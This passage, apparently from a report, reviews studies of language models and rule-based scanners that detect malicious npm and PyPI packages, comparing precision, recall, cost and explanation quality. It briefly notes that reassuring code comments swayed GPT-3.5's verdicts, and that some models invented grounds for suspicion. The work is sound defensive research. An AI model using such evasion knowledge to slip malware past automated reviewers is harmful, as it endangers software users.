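The missed attacks resemble those in the Endor Labs trials. In one case, GPT-4 reported that the code collected sensitive user information and sent it to a remote location, yet gave it a malware score of 0.4, just below the threshold. It gave 0.3 to a package whose install script contained only the name of a security-testing service, though the researchers could not tell what that package was for. GPT-4 identified the suspicious part in both cases. A lower threshold would have caught both packages but also produced more false alarms.

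In other cases, the models failed to detect anything suspicious. Both models cleared a manifest whose install script deleted files, describing it as an ordinary development setup. GPT-4 gave a score of 0 to code that sabotaged another package by preventing a download from finishing. The code loaded modules and compared version numbers, as benign code often does, and it sent no data, so a list of suspicious capabilities would not have helped much.

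The two models mostly missed different packages. Both caught the same 2,057 malicious packages, and together they missed only about 20. Flagging every package that either model flagged would have raised recall to about 99%, but it would also have brought back all of GPT-3.5's false alarms.

Asking one model for several reports was less helpful. Zahan and colleagues found that the reports were often almost identical, even when the model was told to be critical, so later reports tended to repeat earlier mistakes. Some reports gave a high malware score but otherwise only repeated the prompt's placeholder text. The study compared only complete runs of the workflow, so it does not show how much the second reading contributed.

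### A scanner as the first filter

Running GPT-4 on all 18,754 different files cost about $2,014, or 11 cents per file, and took 24 days. GPT-3.5 took just as long but cost $126. Since scanning a whole registry with GPT-4 could cost millions of dollars, Zahan and colleagues calculated the savings from sending the model only the files CodeQL had flagged.

| | All files | Files flagged by CodeQL | Reduction |
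|---|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 18,754 | 4,146 | 78% |
| Cost with GPT-3.5 | $125.65 | $49.13 | 61% |
| Cost with GPT-4 | $2,013.84 | $482.46 | 76% |

The flagged files cost more to analyze on average, presumably because they were longer, so costs fell by a smaller percentage than the number of files did. CodeQL took one day to run.

This division of labor is sensible in theory, since CodeQL misses little and GPT-4 raises few false alarms, but the experiment measured only cost and the number of files. GPT-4 receives only the files that CodeQL flags, so the combination cannot have a higher recall than CodeQL alone. It would miss the 60 malicious packages that CodeQL missed, including any that GPT-4 had caught, as well as any package in which CodeQL flagged a harmless file but not the malicious one. It would probably miss a larger share of new malware, because the queries achieved their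 high recall on kinds of attacks that their authors had already studied.

By 2026, some models had become cheap enough to use as the filter. In *From single pull requests to full software packages*, Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe a system at Datadog in which an inexpensive model screens every package and a more capable one investigates those it flags. They estimate that checking a package of median size costs 2.5 cents, whereas GPT-4 without a filter cost an average of about 35 cents per package version in the SocketAI test. The filter still limits recall, and they had to make it flag packages more readily to avoid missing attacks.

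Neither SocketAI nor the CodeQL filter compared an update with the previous version. Zahan and colleagues left out the query for added dependencies because it raised too many false alarms when they looked at one version at a time. In the axios attack, an added dependency was the only sign of the attack in the package itself. A filter without that query could easily have discarded the manifest. Even if the manifest had reached the model, it would have listed the dependencies without showing which one was new.

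## Comparisons of many detectors on the same packages

Most of the studies so far tested a detector on packages that its own developers chose, which makes the detectors' scores hard to compare. Guo and colleagues ran 11 tools, in 16 variants, on the same collection of npm packages.

They gathered malware from five published collections and from public security advisories. npm had already deleted many of these packages, so they recovered copies from mirrors, sites that duplicate the registry. Three experts spent about 287 hours checking 7,787 package versions and rejected 1,367 (about 18%) because they could not confirm that the code did anything malicious. Studies that use the labels in such collections without checking them may therefore contain a fair number of mistakes.

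To save time, the experts judged intent only at the places GuardDog and OSSGadget had flagged. This may slightly favor those two scanners, because malware they miss is harder to confirm and so more likely to be left out of the benchmark. The final set has 6,420 malicious versions of 4,286 packages, and 7,288 popular harmless packages. Many of the malicious ones are near-copies from the same campaign.

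### Scores on npm

The table shows six of the detectors. SAP and ProfMal are classifiers trained on examples. SAP uses simple statistics about a package's files, and ProfMal uses graphs of the package's behavior. The last column is calculated from the published scores and assumes 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, as before.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision at 73 to 1 |
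|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 97.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% | 33% |
| Packj (static) | 50.4% | 98.7% | 66.7% | 2% |
| SAP (decision tree) | 99.9% | 65.6% | 79.2% | 93% |
| ProfMal | 97.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 38% |
| SocketAI (rebuilt) | 98.2% | 44.4% | 61.2% | 46% |
| IntelGuard | 98.2% | 93.8% | 96.0% | 46% |

IntelGuard, a language-model reviewer, has the best F1 score overall, and GuardDog has the best among tools that don't use a language model. But on a nearly even mix of malicious and harmless packages, F1 gives little weight to false alarms. SAP misses a third of the malware, yet it flagged only about five harmless packages, so it would have by far the highest precision on a realistic mix, where malware is rare. That advantage may not hold up, because SAP was trained on just 102 malicious packages and most of its 140 features only count file types.

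The precision figures in the last column may be too low, because popular packages are an unusually hard test.

### Two reviewers that use the same model

IntelGuard and the rebuilt SocketAI both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard's recall was 49 points higher. SocketAI missed 3,569 malicious packages and IntelGuard missed about 400.

*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) introduced IntelGuard, which has a knowledge base that pairs malicious code with an expert's reasons for calling it malicious. The knowledge base comes from 8,024 threat reports, according to the paper. To check a package, IntelGuard cuts the files into slices, retrieves similar examples of known malware, and has a language model judge each slice against them.

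SocketAI gives the model only the code. Guo and colleagues offer three reasons for its low recall. The second round's instruction to doubt earlier findings often led the model to withdraw correct ones. The model also gave cautious scores, so real malware fell below the 0.5 threshold. Finally, the rebuilt version read at most 20 files per package, so it could miss the file with the malicious code.

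The file limit probably matters least. The malicious code was in `index.js` in 47% of the packages and in the manifest's scripts in 38%, and both files are usually in a package's top folder. The instruction to doubt is a better explanation, but it can't be the only one, because the original SocketAI gave GPT-4 the same instruction and reached 96% recall. A smaller model may drop correct findings more easily.

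The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two reviewers also differ in how they divide the code and in whether they critique their own output. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment and introduces PyGuard, a reviewer for Python packages.

PyGuard's developers ran four rule-based scanners on about 18,000 PyPI packages and collected the code the scanners flagged, whether correctly or not. GPT-4.1 translated each piece into a sequence of actions, such as "create socket" followed by "establish TCP connection". An algorithm then selected 304 sequences that distinguish malicious from harmless code. If a new package matches a sequence found only in malware or only in harmless code, PyGuard classifies it immediately. Otherwise, it retrieves similar cases of both kinds and has the model compare them.

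The developers also gave GPT-4.1 the code without any of this knowledge:

| PyPI test set | GPT-4.1 alone: precision | GPT-4.1 alone: recall | PyGuard: precision | PyGuard: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages held back from the original collection | 94.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Newer packages | 96.6% | 78.8% | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Artificially obfuscated packages | 61.7% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 99.0% |

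On the first set, GPT-4.1 missed very little malware even without the extra knowledge. The knowledge mainly reduced false alarms, from 115 to 2 on that set and from 637 to 25 on the obfuscated packages. With the knowledge, GPT-4.1 mini did about as well as the full model. These results suggest that a model doesn't need retrieved examples to recognize most familiar malware, and that SocketAI's low recall is due in large part to its procedure and to the smaller model.

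The gain in recall on newer packages is less certain. The published error counts imply that GPT-4.1 on its own was tested on all 1,097 malicious packages in that set, while PyGuard's score covers only about 840.

The PyGuard study also rebuilt SocketAI, this time with GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, and measured 88% recall on the first set. The 44% therefore applies to one rebuilt version on one benchmark, and Socket's own product may do much better.

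IntelGuard's win warrants caution for two reasons. First, five of its eight authors also wrote the benchmark study, and PyGuard has a similar overlap. The benchmark and evaluation code are public, so other researchers can check the result. Second, IntelGuard's knowledge base may include reports about the test packages, since much of the malware came from public collections and advisories. Guo and colleagues do not describe removing such reports. If there were many, part of the 93.8% recall would come from recognizing known attacks.

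IntelGuard wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless packages in the benchmark, compared with 0.5% in its developers' first test.

### Attacks that the tools miss

Detection depends heavily on what the malware does. Most of the malicious packages collect details about the computer, run commands or send data out, and often do all three. On average, the tools detected 85% of packages that both collected details and sent data out, compared with 40% for collecting alone and 72% for sending alone. SAP's rate rose from 3% to 79% when the two were combined.

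The tools did worst at detecting web page tampering, code generated at runtime, and credential theft, which uses the same functions as an ordinary login. IntelGuard caught 98.5% of the packages that sent out data but only 62.5% of those that tampered with web pages.

The benchmark labels only 232 of the 6,420 packages as credential theft, so this weakness barely affects the overall scores. The weakness matters more for hijacked packages, since stealing credentials was central to both the Shai-Hulud and cacheable attacks.

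About 80% of the malicious packages used no evasion techniques. Packages that combined four or more techniques were caught by more tools than those that used two or three, because heavy obfuscation is easy to notice. For every technique, IntelGuard detected at least two-thirds of the packages that used it, and it averaged 81%. OSSGadget's simple text patterns did equally well but raised far more false alarms.

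The malware also became simpler. The average number of sensitive calls per package fell from 12.5 in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023, and SAP's recall fell from 87% to 39% because the newer malware looked more like ordinary code. IntelGuard stayed above 91% in every period from 2021 on. Guo and colleagues credit GuardDog's good results on the most recent malware to rule updates. But they ran only one version of GuardDog, and its maintainers may have written some of those rules after seeing the attacks, which wouldn't be possible on the first day of a new attack.

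### Speed and combinations

In the npm benchmark, GuardDog took 2.6 seconds per package and SocketAI took 146, on packages with 47 files on average. The PyGuard study measured 165 seconds and 16 cents per package for SocketAI, against 34 seconds and 2 cents for PyGuard, which often reaches a verdict without a final judgment from the model. GuardDog took 25 seconds per package in that study, about ten times as long as in the npm benchmark, so speeds depend a lot on the packages and computers used.

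Two detectors can be combined by flagging a package if either one flags it, which raises recall, or only if both do, which raises precision. Under the first rule, a detector is worth adding if it finds malware that the other misses and adds few false alarms. SocketAI has poor recall on its own but is worth adding to GuardDog. Based on the published scores, it would add about 335 detections and only about 45 false alarms, bringing the pair's F1 to 95.8%, nearly as high as IntelGuard's.

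Packj is a poor tool to combine with GuardDog under this rule. GuardDog missed 647 malicious packages, so Packj could add at most that many detections, but it would also add more than 6,000 false alarms, lowering precision from 97% to about 50%. Combining two tools that use the same features also helps little, because they tend to miss the same packages.

The best pair by F1 was IntelGuard with MalPacDetector, a trained classifier, at 97.0% under the "either" rule. But the choice of rule depends on how rare attacks are, as the results for GuardDog and IntelGuard show:

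| Rule | Recall | F1 in the benchmark | Precision at 73 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard alone | 93.8% | 96.0% | 46% |
| Flag if either does | 97.4% | 96.7% | 27% |
| Flag only if both do | 86.3% | 92.4% | 75% |

The "either" rule looks best in the benchmark. At a ratio of 73 to 1, however, nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false, compared with a quarter under the "both" rule.

This also affects Guo and colleagues' advice to companies. They recommend combining IntelGuard with MalPacDetector under the "either" rule, and suggest saving money by screening every package with a fast tool such as GuardDog and sending only the flagged ones to the language model. Screening this way works like the "both" rule, and with GuardDog, recall would be 86%, well below the recommended pair's 97%.

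### A test with more harmless packages

Toda and Mori (2026), in *CHASE*, used a less even mixture of 500 malicious PyPI packages and 2,500 harmless ones chosen at random from new uploads. CHASE is an agentic reviewer, meaning it can gather more evidence before it decides. One model plans the investigation and writes the report, and two assistants running on a smaller model carry out its requests. The first assistant decodes hidden code and can run pieces of it in isolation. The second downloads files from suspicious addresses and searches the web.

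In one case, CHASE decoded a hidden command, found that it downloaded a program from a Dropbox address, and looked up the address in VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from security companies. Seven companies had already flagged the address.

CHASE flagged 492 of the 500 malicious packages and ran out of time on the other eight. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished, a false-positive rate of 0.08%. If harmless packages outnumbered malicious ones 73 to 1, its precision would be about 94%, although an estimate based on two false alarms could easily be off by several percentage points. On a second or third attempt, CHASE correctly classified every package that had timed out.

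In both false alarms, CHASE mistook insecure code for malicious code, as GPT-3.5 had done in the SocketAI test. In the example Toda and Mori describe, the installation script set the package's version number by running the contents of another file, which is a risky but old and common practice. CHASE could not check that the other file was harmless, because it reads only the installation script, the package's main `__init__.py` file, and the files that `__init__.py` imports. Past research found that about 12% of malicious PyPI packages don't attack during installation or when a program imports them, and CHASE may miss some of these.

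CHASE's web access may also make the test too easy. Other people had already identified the malware, so security companies could have flagged the addresses and published reports on the packages. CHASE would find less online about a new attack. The median analysis took four and a half minutes, but ten ran at once on a single graphics processor, which works out to under 30 seconds per package.

### Why GuardDog's scores vary so much

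All of these studies included GuardDog, so comparing its results across them helps show how much the choice of packages matters. The table also includes results from *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of another language-model reviewer. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Harmless packages per malicious one | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
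|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm, main benchmark | 1.1 | 97% | 90% | 2.5% |
| npm, PyGuard study | 1.2 | 97% | 89% | 2% |
| npm, MalTotal study | 1.8 | 76% | 84% | 15% |
| PyPI, PyGuard study | 1.0 | 92% | 94% | about 6% |
| PyPI, PyGuard study, newer packages | 0.9 | 89% | 68% | about 6% |
| PyPI, MalTotal study | 1.0 | 92% | 93% | 7% |
| PyPI, CHASE study | 5.0 | 67% | 85% | 8% |

The low precision in the CHASE study is mostly due to the mix of harmless and malicious packages in the test. With equal numbers of each, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of 91%, close to the other PyPI results.

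The mixture cannot explain the differences in the last column. GuardDog uses different rules for Python and JavaScript, and some of the Python rules flag things that harmless installation scripts do. In the PyGuard study, 58% of GuardDog's errors came from a rule about running code, which flagged packages that only looked up their own version number. Toda and Mori found that GuardDog flagged harmless calls to programs such as the gcc compiler. Every package in their test had an installation script, so these rules had many chances to fire.

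The gap between 2.5% and 15% on npm is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues counted a package as flagged if GuardDog raised any alert. Guo and colleagues seem to have done the same, since the number of malicious packages without any match equals the number GuardDog missed, so the counting rule probably doesn't explain the gap. The likely causes are differences in the harmless packages chosen and in the version of GuardDog, whose rules change over time.

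Recall depends on which attacks a collection contains. GuardDog's recall fell from 94% to 68% when Guo and colleagues switched to newer PyPI malware, even though it caught 91% of the npm malware from 2024 and 2025 in the main benchmark. Attackers often publish the same code under many names, so the 8,543 malicious packages PyGuard learned from contained only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code. These copies make swings in recall larger, because one rule that matches a large campaign can add hundreds of detections. Zhao and colleagues removed near-copies from their collection for this reason.

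A difference of a few points between tools tested in separate studies is therefore very weak evidence that one is better. Even within one study, the ranking may depend on whether the malware is old or new.

### Malware that a model has already seen

The SocketAI test did not show how much the models' results depended on malware in their training data. Zhao and colleagues examined this question with MalTotal. Their reviewer finds sensitive calls, traces backward to the code that affects them, and gives the model only those parts. This cut the text sent to the model by 94% in one trial. It also raised recall on Python packages to 97%, from 91% with whole files, presumably because the model received less irrelevant code.

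Their main collection dates from before May 2024. For comparison, they took 260 malicious packages published after January 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were already out by then, so these packages could not have been in either model's training data.

| Model and language | F1 on older packages | F1 on newer packages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 96.3% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, JavaScript | 91.0% | 90.8% |
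| GPT-4o, Python | 97.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o, JavaScript | 93.1% | 89.2% |

The scores fell by at most five points, so memorized training data cannot explain most of MalTotal's success. It may not explain the drop either. GuardDog has no training data to memorize, yet its recall fell by 26 points on newer malware in the PyGuard study, so newer attacks can be harder to detect for other reasons. With only 130 new packages per language, chance could also move recall by several points. DeepSeek-V3's recall on JavaScript rose from 88.9% to 92.5%.

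MalTotal's precision fell much more in real use than it did on newer malware. Zhao and colleagues ran it on about 120,000 GitHub repositories that other researchers had singled out for suspicious patterns of popularity. MalTotal flagged 1,553 of them. Reviewers confirmed 564 as malicious and rejected 502 as false alarms, many of them remote-administration tools and system monitors. The other 487 openly described themselves as security research, penetration-testing tools or malware collections. Precision was 36%, or 68% if those 487 count as correct, compared with at least 93% in every language on the benchmark. The scan still found 564 previously unknown malicious repositories for a total of $338, which is a good result.

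### A small classifier trained on model-written labels

A language model can also label training data for a much smaller model, which then does the scanning. *MOLOT System Card* (Lopatkin, Mitrofanov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the security company Positive Technologies. MOLOT turns the calls in each file into a list of activities, such as using the network or starting a process. BERT, a small language model from 2018, then classifies the list.

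Existing collections usually label whole packages as malicious without identifying the malicious files. Experts labeled 394 malicious files by hand, and the team used these to choose a prompt and two larger models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS 120B. The two models found malicious activity in 98% and 99% of the expert-labeled files, and each wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of files from trusted projects as malicious. The models then labeled about 32,000 files from malicious packages, enough to train the classifier.

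On the company's own test packages, MOLOT had an F1 of 92% for Python and 94% for JavaScript, compared with 74% and 79% for OSSGadget. The classifier takes a fraction of a second per package, but preparing its input takes about 20 seconds.

The team first reproduced Cerebro, an earlier BERT classifier. Its nearly perfect scores were misleading because the input included file and function names, which the classifier had learned to rely on. It cleared a malicious package called tiktok_session_lite_sdk with almost complete confidence because "session" was common in the names of harmless files. After the team removed the names and switched to classifying single files, F1 dropped to 95% for JavaScript and 89% for Python. Better descriptions of the activities recovered part of the loss, and the retrained classifier flagged the TikTok package.

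Lopatkin and colleagues then ran MOLOT for two months on the packages that the company's programmers requested. It scanned 2,672 packages and flagged 9.24% of them, about 247. Experts reviewed every one and found no malware. On the team's small public benchmark, MOLOT had a false-positive rate of about 9% and a precision of about 90%. In real use, the false-positive rate was almost the same, but precision was zero because the programmers had apparently not requested any malicious packages.

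## Whether a model can name the suspicious behaviour

Someone who receives only a verdict of "malicious" still has to find the suspicious code and work out what it does. An explanation such as "this line sends your environment variables to an outside server" gives them one claim to check, which also helps someone deciding whether to merge a pull request. Finding the code takes time because there is usually little of it. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, found that only about 7% of the 90,527 lines they examined in malicious Python packages were malicious.

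Rule-based scanners can usually point to a suspicious line, since each rule matches specific code. But Toda and Mori point out that GuardDog's explanations are stock descriptions attached to function names. A language model can describe what the package itself does, though the description may be wrong.

A model can also give the right verdict with the wrong explanation, for example by flagging a package for its author's odd email address while missing the code that steals passwords. A test that scores only verdicts would count this as a success. *MalGuard* (2025), which introduces another PyPI detector, lists explanation as an open problem because most work has focused on yes-or-no classification.

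### Forty-seven indicators

To score explanations, researchers need to know what is malicious inside each package. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues drew 370 packages at random from a registry of more than 9,500 malicious PyPI packages. One team member read the code, described each malicious part, and sorted the descriptions into 47 indicators in seven categories. An indicator is a specific piece of code or metadata that makes a package malicious. In a pilot, this work took 75 to 120 minutes per package.

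| Category | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution mechanism | 708 | Running a shell command |
| Defense evasion | 688 | Hiding error messages |
| Metadata manipulation | 519 | Giving a false author name |
| System impact | 411 | Collecting the computer's name and username |
| Execution stage | 291 | Running code during installation |
| Exfiltration | 174 | Sending credentials to an outside server |
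| Network operations | 171 | Downloading a program from an attacker's server |

A single line can have several indicators. One package copied all of the computer's environment variables, encoded them in base64, and put them into a web request to an outside address. The dataset labels this "data exfiltration".

A second author independently labeled 37 of the packages. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but some labels overlap. The published example of "environment modification" adds a Windows registry entry that runs a program at the next login, which could just as well count as "startup file persistence".

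### Verdicts and indicators scored separately

Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 13 models to decide whether a package was malicious and, in a separate task, to name the indicators in a malicious package. They tried five kinds of prompt: a plain question, a question with worked examples, an instruction to reason step by step, a vote among several attempts, and an instruction to explore several lines of reasoning. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

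The table shows averages over all prompts and temperatures for seven of the models. The indicator score is a weighted F1, an average in which common indicators count for more.

| Model | Verdict F1 | Indicator F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Devstral 24B | 0.42 | 0.41 |
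| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Mean of all 13 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

A model gets no credit in the indicator score if it recognizes the general kind of behavior but picks the wrong specific label. The score may therefore understate how useful the model's explanations are to a human reviewer, who mainly needs to know that a package sends data out, not which of five kinds of exfiltration it uses.

Ryan and colleagues interpret the gap between the two tasks as evidence of shallow understanding. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because choosing several labels out of 47 is harder than answering yes or no. Even a model that understood the code well would probably score lower on the labelling task.

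The comparison shows that a model's verdict score is a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. GPT-4.1 had the highest verdict score by a wide margin but scored below Llama on indicators. The indicator ranking is uncertain, though, because another table in *Mind the Gap* lists GPT-4.1's average indicator score as 0.25 instead of 0.44.

### What the models recognized, missed and invented

The researchers ran Llama, which had the highest weighted F1 score, on all 370 malicious packages. The table compares its results with the averages for all 13 models, which come from smaller samples.

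| Indicator | Instances | Llama F1 | Mean F1 of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Execution** | | | |
| Running a shell command | 244 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Running code stored as text | 81 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Loading a module under a name built at runtime | 46 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| **Network** | | | |
| Downloading a compiled program | 22 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Reverse shell | 9 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Connecting to a suspicious address | 76 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
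| Fetching a malicious payload after installation | 37 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| **Secret access** | | | |
| Sending out credentials or similar data | 114 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Sending out whole files | 15 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Searching for cryptocurrency wallets | 14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Models did best on indicators with a recognizable form, such as a call to `exec()` or a download of an `.exe` file. They did worse when only the context made the code suspicious, as with a connection to an attacker's server.

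Some scores may be low because the models confused one label with another. Llama scored 0.77 for code that overrides the normal installation command but 0.17 for code placed directly in the installation file, although both run during installation. The models may also have reported cryptocurrency wallet theft under another label, which could explain the score of zero in that category. Ryan and colleagues instead suggest that the models lacked training data on wallet files.

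Indicators that reveal little about what a package does also raise Llama's overall score. Its F1, weighted by the number of instances, is about 0.52. It falls to about 0.45 without hidden error messages and suspicious author names, which together make up a fifth of all instances.

The researchers also checked the reasoning in 100 of Llama's responses and judged 83 correct, 6 partly correct and 11 incorrect. This result is much better than the indicator scores suggest, but the check covered only the reasons Llama gave, not the indicators it left out.

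Llama's mistakes included inventing grounds for suspicion. It treated a standard Python packaging tool as malicious, flagged a label saying that a package ran on Windows, and flagged a harmless piece of base64 decoding without examining what was decoded. It also repeatedly flagged addresses from Proton Mail, a privacy-focused email service. Its confidence scores sometimes helped distinguish strong grounds from weak ones. It gave 0.95 or more to a reverse shell and a hidden window, but only 0.5 to a generic email address.

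### Which factors mattered

Model size had almost no correlation with indicator scores (0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match exactly). The correlations for temperature (−0.13) and prompt complexity (0.20) were also small enough to be due to chance. Cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program, had a correlation of only −0.04.

These results don't rule out a benefit from larger models, because with only 13 models a correlation must exceed roughly 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison of prompts and temperatures is also limited, because each combination used a different random sample of 37 packages.

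The prompt strongly affected verdicts. Average F1 was 0.65 with a plain question, 0.75 when models explored several lines of reasoning, and 0.21 with worked examples. Calling every package malicious would have scored about 0.18, which suggests that many models given worked examples may have flagged nearly every package. GPT-4.1, however, scored 1.0 with worked examples.

At temperature zero, repeated runs gave almost the same indicator scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. At 0.5, the standard deviation rose to about 0.11. A low temperature therefore suits a team that wants the same explanation each time, although a model can also repeat the same mistake.

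### A small test on short packages

The full collection contained 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless packages, but the verdict test used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless ones. Perfect results on a sample that small are consistent with a true recall as low as 69% and a false-positive rate as high as 4%. At a 4% false-positive rate, with 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, precision would be about 25% even with perfect recall.

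Many models scored 0.92 in at least one setting, but no combination of hits and errors on exactly 10 malicious packages produces that number. Perhaps the researchers left out some unusable responses.

To match the short malicious packages, the researchers chose the shortest harmless packages with at least 20 lines, so none had more than 260. Their short length probably kept false alarms down, as in the SocketAI test. Twelve of the 13 models were open, many of them small, so the averages are a poor guide to what the best models could do, even at the time.

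### Triage and newer models

Ryan and colleagues conclude that language models should support other tools rather than work alone. They recommend Llama as a first filter and GPT-4.1 for rare or ambiguous cases. Keeping a person involved is sensible because about one explanation in six is at least partly wrong. The evidence for using Llama as the filter is weak because it consists of indicator scores from packages already known to be malicious. Most packages a filter checks are harmless, and Llama's average verdict F1 was only 0.70.

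Even when models are used only for triage, they need to give good explanations so that whoever handles the alarms can quickly dismiss the false ones. The indicator test included no harmless packages, so it doesn't measure how often models invent problems in them.

In a small survey, Toda and Mori asked three security professionals to compare CHASE's reports on one harmless and two malicious packages with the source code. Accuracy ratings averaged between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5 for all three packages. But when the professionals rated whether a report gave them enough confidence to make a decision, they gave the harmless package's report 3.0 and the malicious packages' reports 4.0. CHASE tended to pad reports on harmless code with theoretical risks, even though its verdicts were almost always right.

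Nobody appears to have published scores for a newer model on the 47 indicators. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it scored only the verdicts that GPT-5.6 Luna and two other models gave on 512 large npm files. With a single prompt, Luna missed 58 of the 166 malicious files and raised no false alarms on the 346 harmless ones. About 30% of all the files were too long for it to read, and the researchers counted these as cleared. After their tool decoded and shortened the code, and split files that were still too long, Luna missed 32 malicious files and still raised no false alarms.

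In one example from the tool's developers, DeepSeek V4 Flash first described an obfuscated file as probably a legitimate library for Google Ads. After the tool decoded the file, the model named the function that sent system information and license credentials to an outside address. This is a single case chosen by the developers, but it suggests that models give some bad explanations because they can't read the code, not because they misjudge its behavior.

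## Tests on package updates, where only the changed code is read

Long files are less of a problem for a model that reads only what an update changes. Established packages tend to release small changes often, so the diff between two versions is usually much smaller than the package. A diff also separates new code from old, so a dependency like the one added to axios would stand out. Some companies already give diffs to models, as Datadog does with its own pull requests.

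*Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm* (Wyss, Tassio and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models detect malicious updates from only the changed code. It focused on updates because some whole packages don't fit in a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. GPT-4o's limit was 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and more than one in six npm packages exceeds that. A reviewer can split a long package into chunks, but a chunk may lack the code needed to understand it. Models also tend to overlook things in long inputs that do fit.

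### Condensing a diff

An ordinary diff still contains many changes that don't matter, such as reworded comments and renamed variables. Wyss and colleagues wrote a tool that removes most of them.

The tool first runs every JavaScript file in both versions through a minifier, a program that strips out comments and gives variables short standard names. A second program then restores the line breaks. Files that differed only in comments, layout or variable names now look nearly the same.

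However, the new names can create false differences. If an update adds one variable near the top of a file, the minifier may rename every variable after it, and a line-by-line comparison would treat every line with a renamed variable as new. The tool therefore uses Dolos, a plagiarism detector for code, to find long sequences that appear in both versions of a file and remove them. The standard `diff` program then compares what is left.

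| What the model reads | Average tokens | Average input cost with GPT-4 Turbo | Share over the 128,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package | 546,363 | $5.46 | 16.9% |
| Ordinary diff | 115,895 | $1.16 | 7.2% |
| Condensed diff | 25,246 | $0.25 | 1.5% |

Condensed diffs were on average 95.4% smaller than whole packages. Five out of six packages fit within the size limit, but a few were so large that the average package was more than four times the limit. Those few dominate the 95.4% figure, so the reduction for a typical package may be quite different.

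Removing comments also protects against reassuring comments like those that changed GPT-3.5's verdicts in Plate's trials. But condensing can remove useful context. For example, if an update to the invented library from the first section changed only the value of `statusUrl`, the condensed diff would contain the new address but perhaps not the old lines that send a token there. Without those lines, the change would look trivial.

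Wyss and colleagues measured how much condensing saves but not whether it makes verdicts more accurate, because they never had the same models judge whole packages or ordinary diffs. The best evidence that condensing might improve accuracy is indirect. MalTotal caught more Python malware when its model read only the relevant code instead of whole files.

### Turning a written answer into a verdict

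The prompt is much simpler than SocketAI's. It assigns the model the role of program analyst, provides the condensed diff, and instructs the model to analyze the update's behavior, identify anything potentially malicious, and then state whether the update is malicious. The model gives one free-text response per update.

A program then has to classify the model's answer as yes or no. Wyss and colleagues avoided asking for one-word answers because models sometimes write more anyway, and because such answers would leave out the reasoning. They also rejected numerical scores, which can contradict the accompanying text.

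A small language model converts each answer into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A conventional classifier then sorts the embeddings into "malicious" and "benign". To train the classifier, the researchers read the answers for 600 updates and labeled each answer by its conclusion, even if that conclusion was wrong.

In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest, this step was almost perfectly accurate at interpreting answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. It did worse with Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 91.8% precision and 96.2% recall. Gemini's answers were less consistent, and five were streams of seemingly random words. Some of the errors counted against Gemini may therefore be mistakes in interpreting its answers.

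### Results on attacks and ordinary updates

The test used three collections:

- 46 malicious updates from real attacks, including the hijackings of ua-parser-js, coa and rc.
- 163 malicious clones, which are copies of well-known packages with malware added. The researchers found the original of each one and treated the clone as an update to it.
- 2,000 typical updates: the latest update to each of the 1,000 most depended-upon npm packages and to each of 1,000 packages chosen at random. The researchers assumed that these were harmless because none had a malware advisory.

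| Model | Malicious samples flagged | False alarms in 1,000 popular packages | False alarms in 1,000 random packages | Overall false-positive rate | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 209 of 209 | 1 | 7 | 0.4% | 9.9 seconds |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 209 of 209 | 7 | 9 | 0.8% | 17.2 seconds |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 209 of 209 | 19 | 56 | 3.8% | 3.7 seconds |

All three models caught everything, so their accuracy differed only in false alarms. GPT-4o raised the fewest, and its tokens cost half as much as GPT-4 Turbo's. Preparing the diff took a median of 2.3 seconds, although two of the 2,000 typical updates took more than an hour because they contained very large files. With GPT-4o, the whole process took a median of 11.6 seconds and an average of 35.6 seconds.

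Six of GPT-4o's eight false alarms involved operations that attackers also use, such as starting processes, changing files or fetching outside scripts. The other two involved large deletions, which also accounted for about half of Gemini's false alarms. In one case, a package's author had replaced its working files with a deprecation notice, and all three models flagged the update as malicious.

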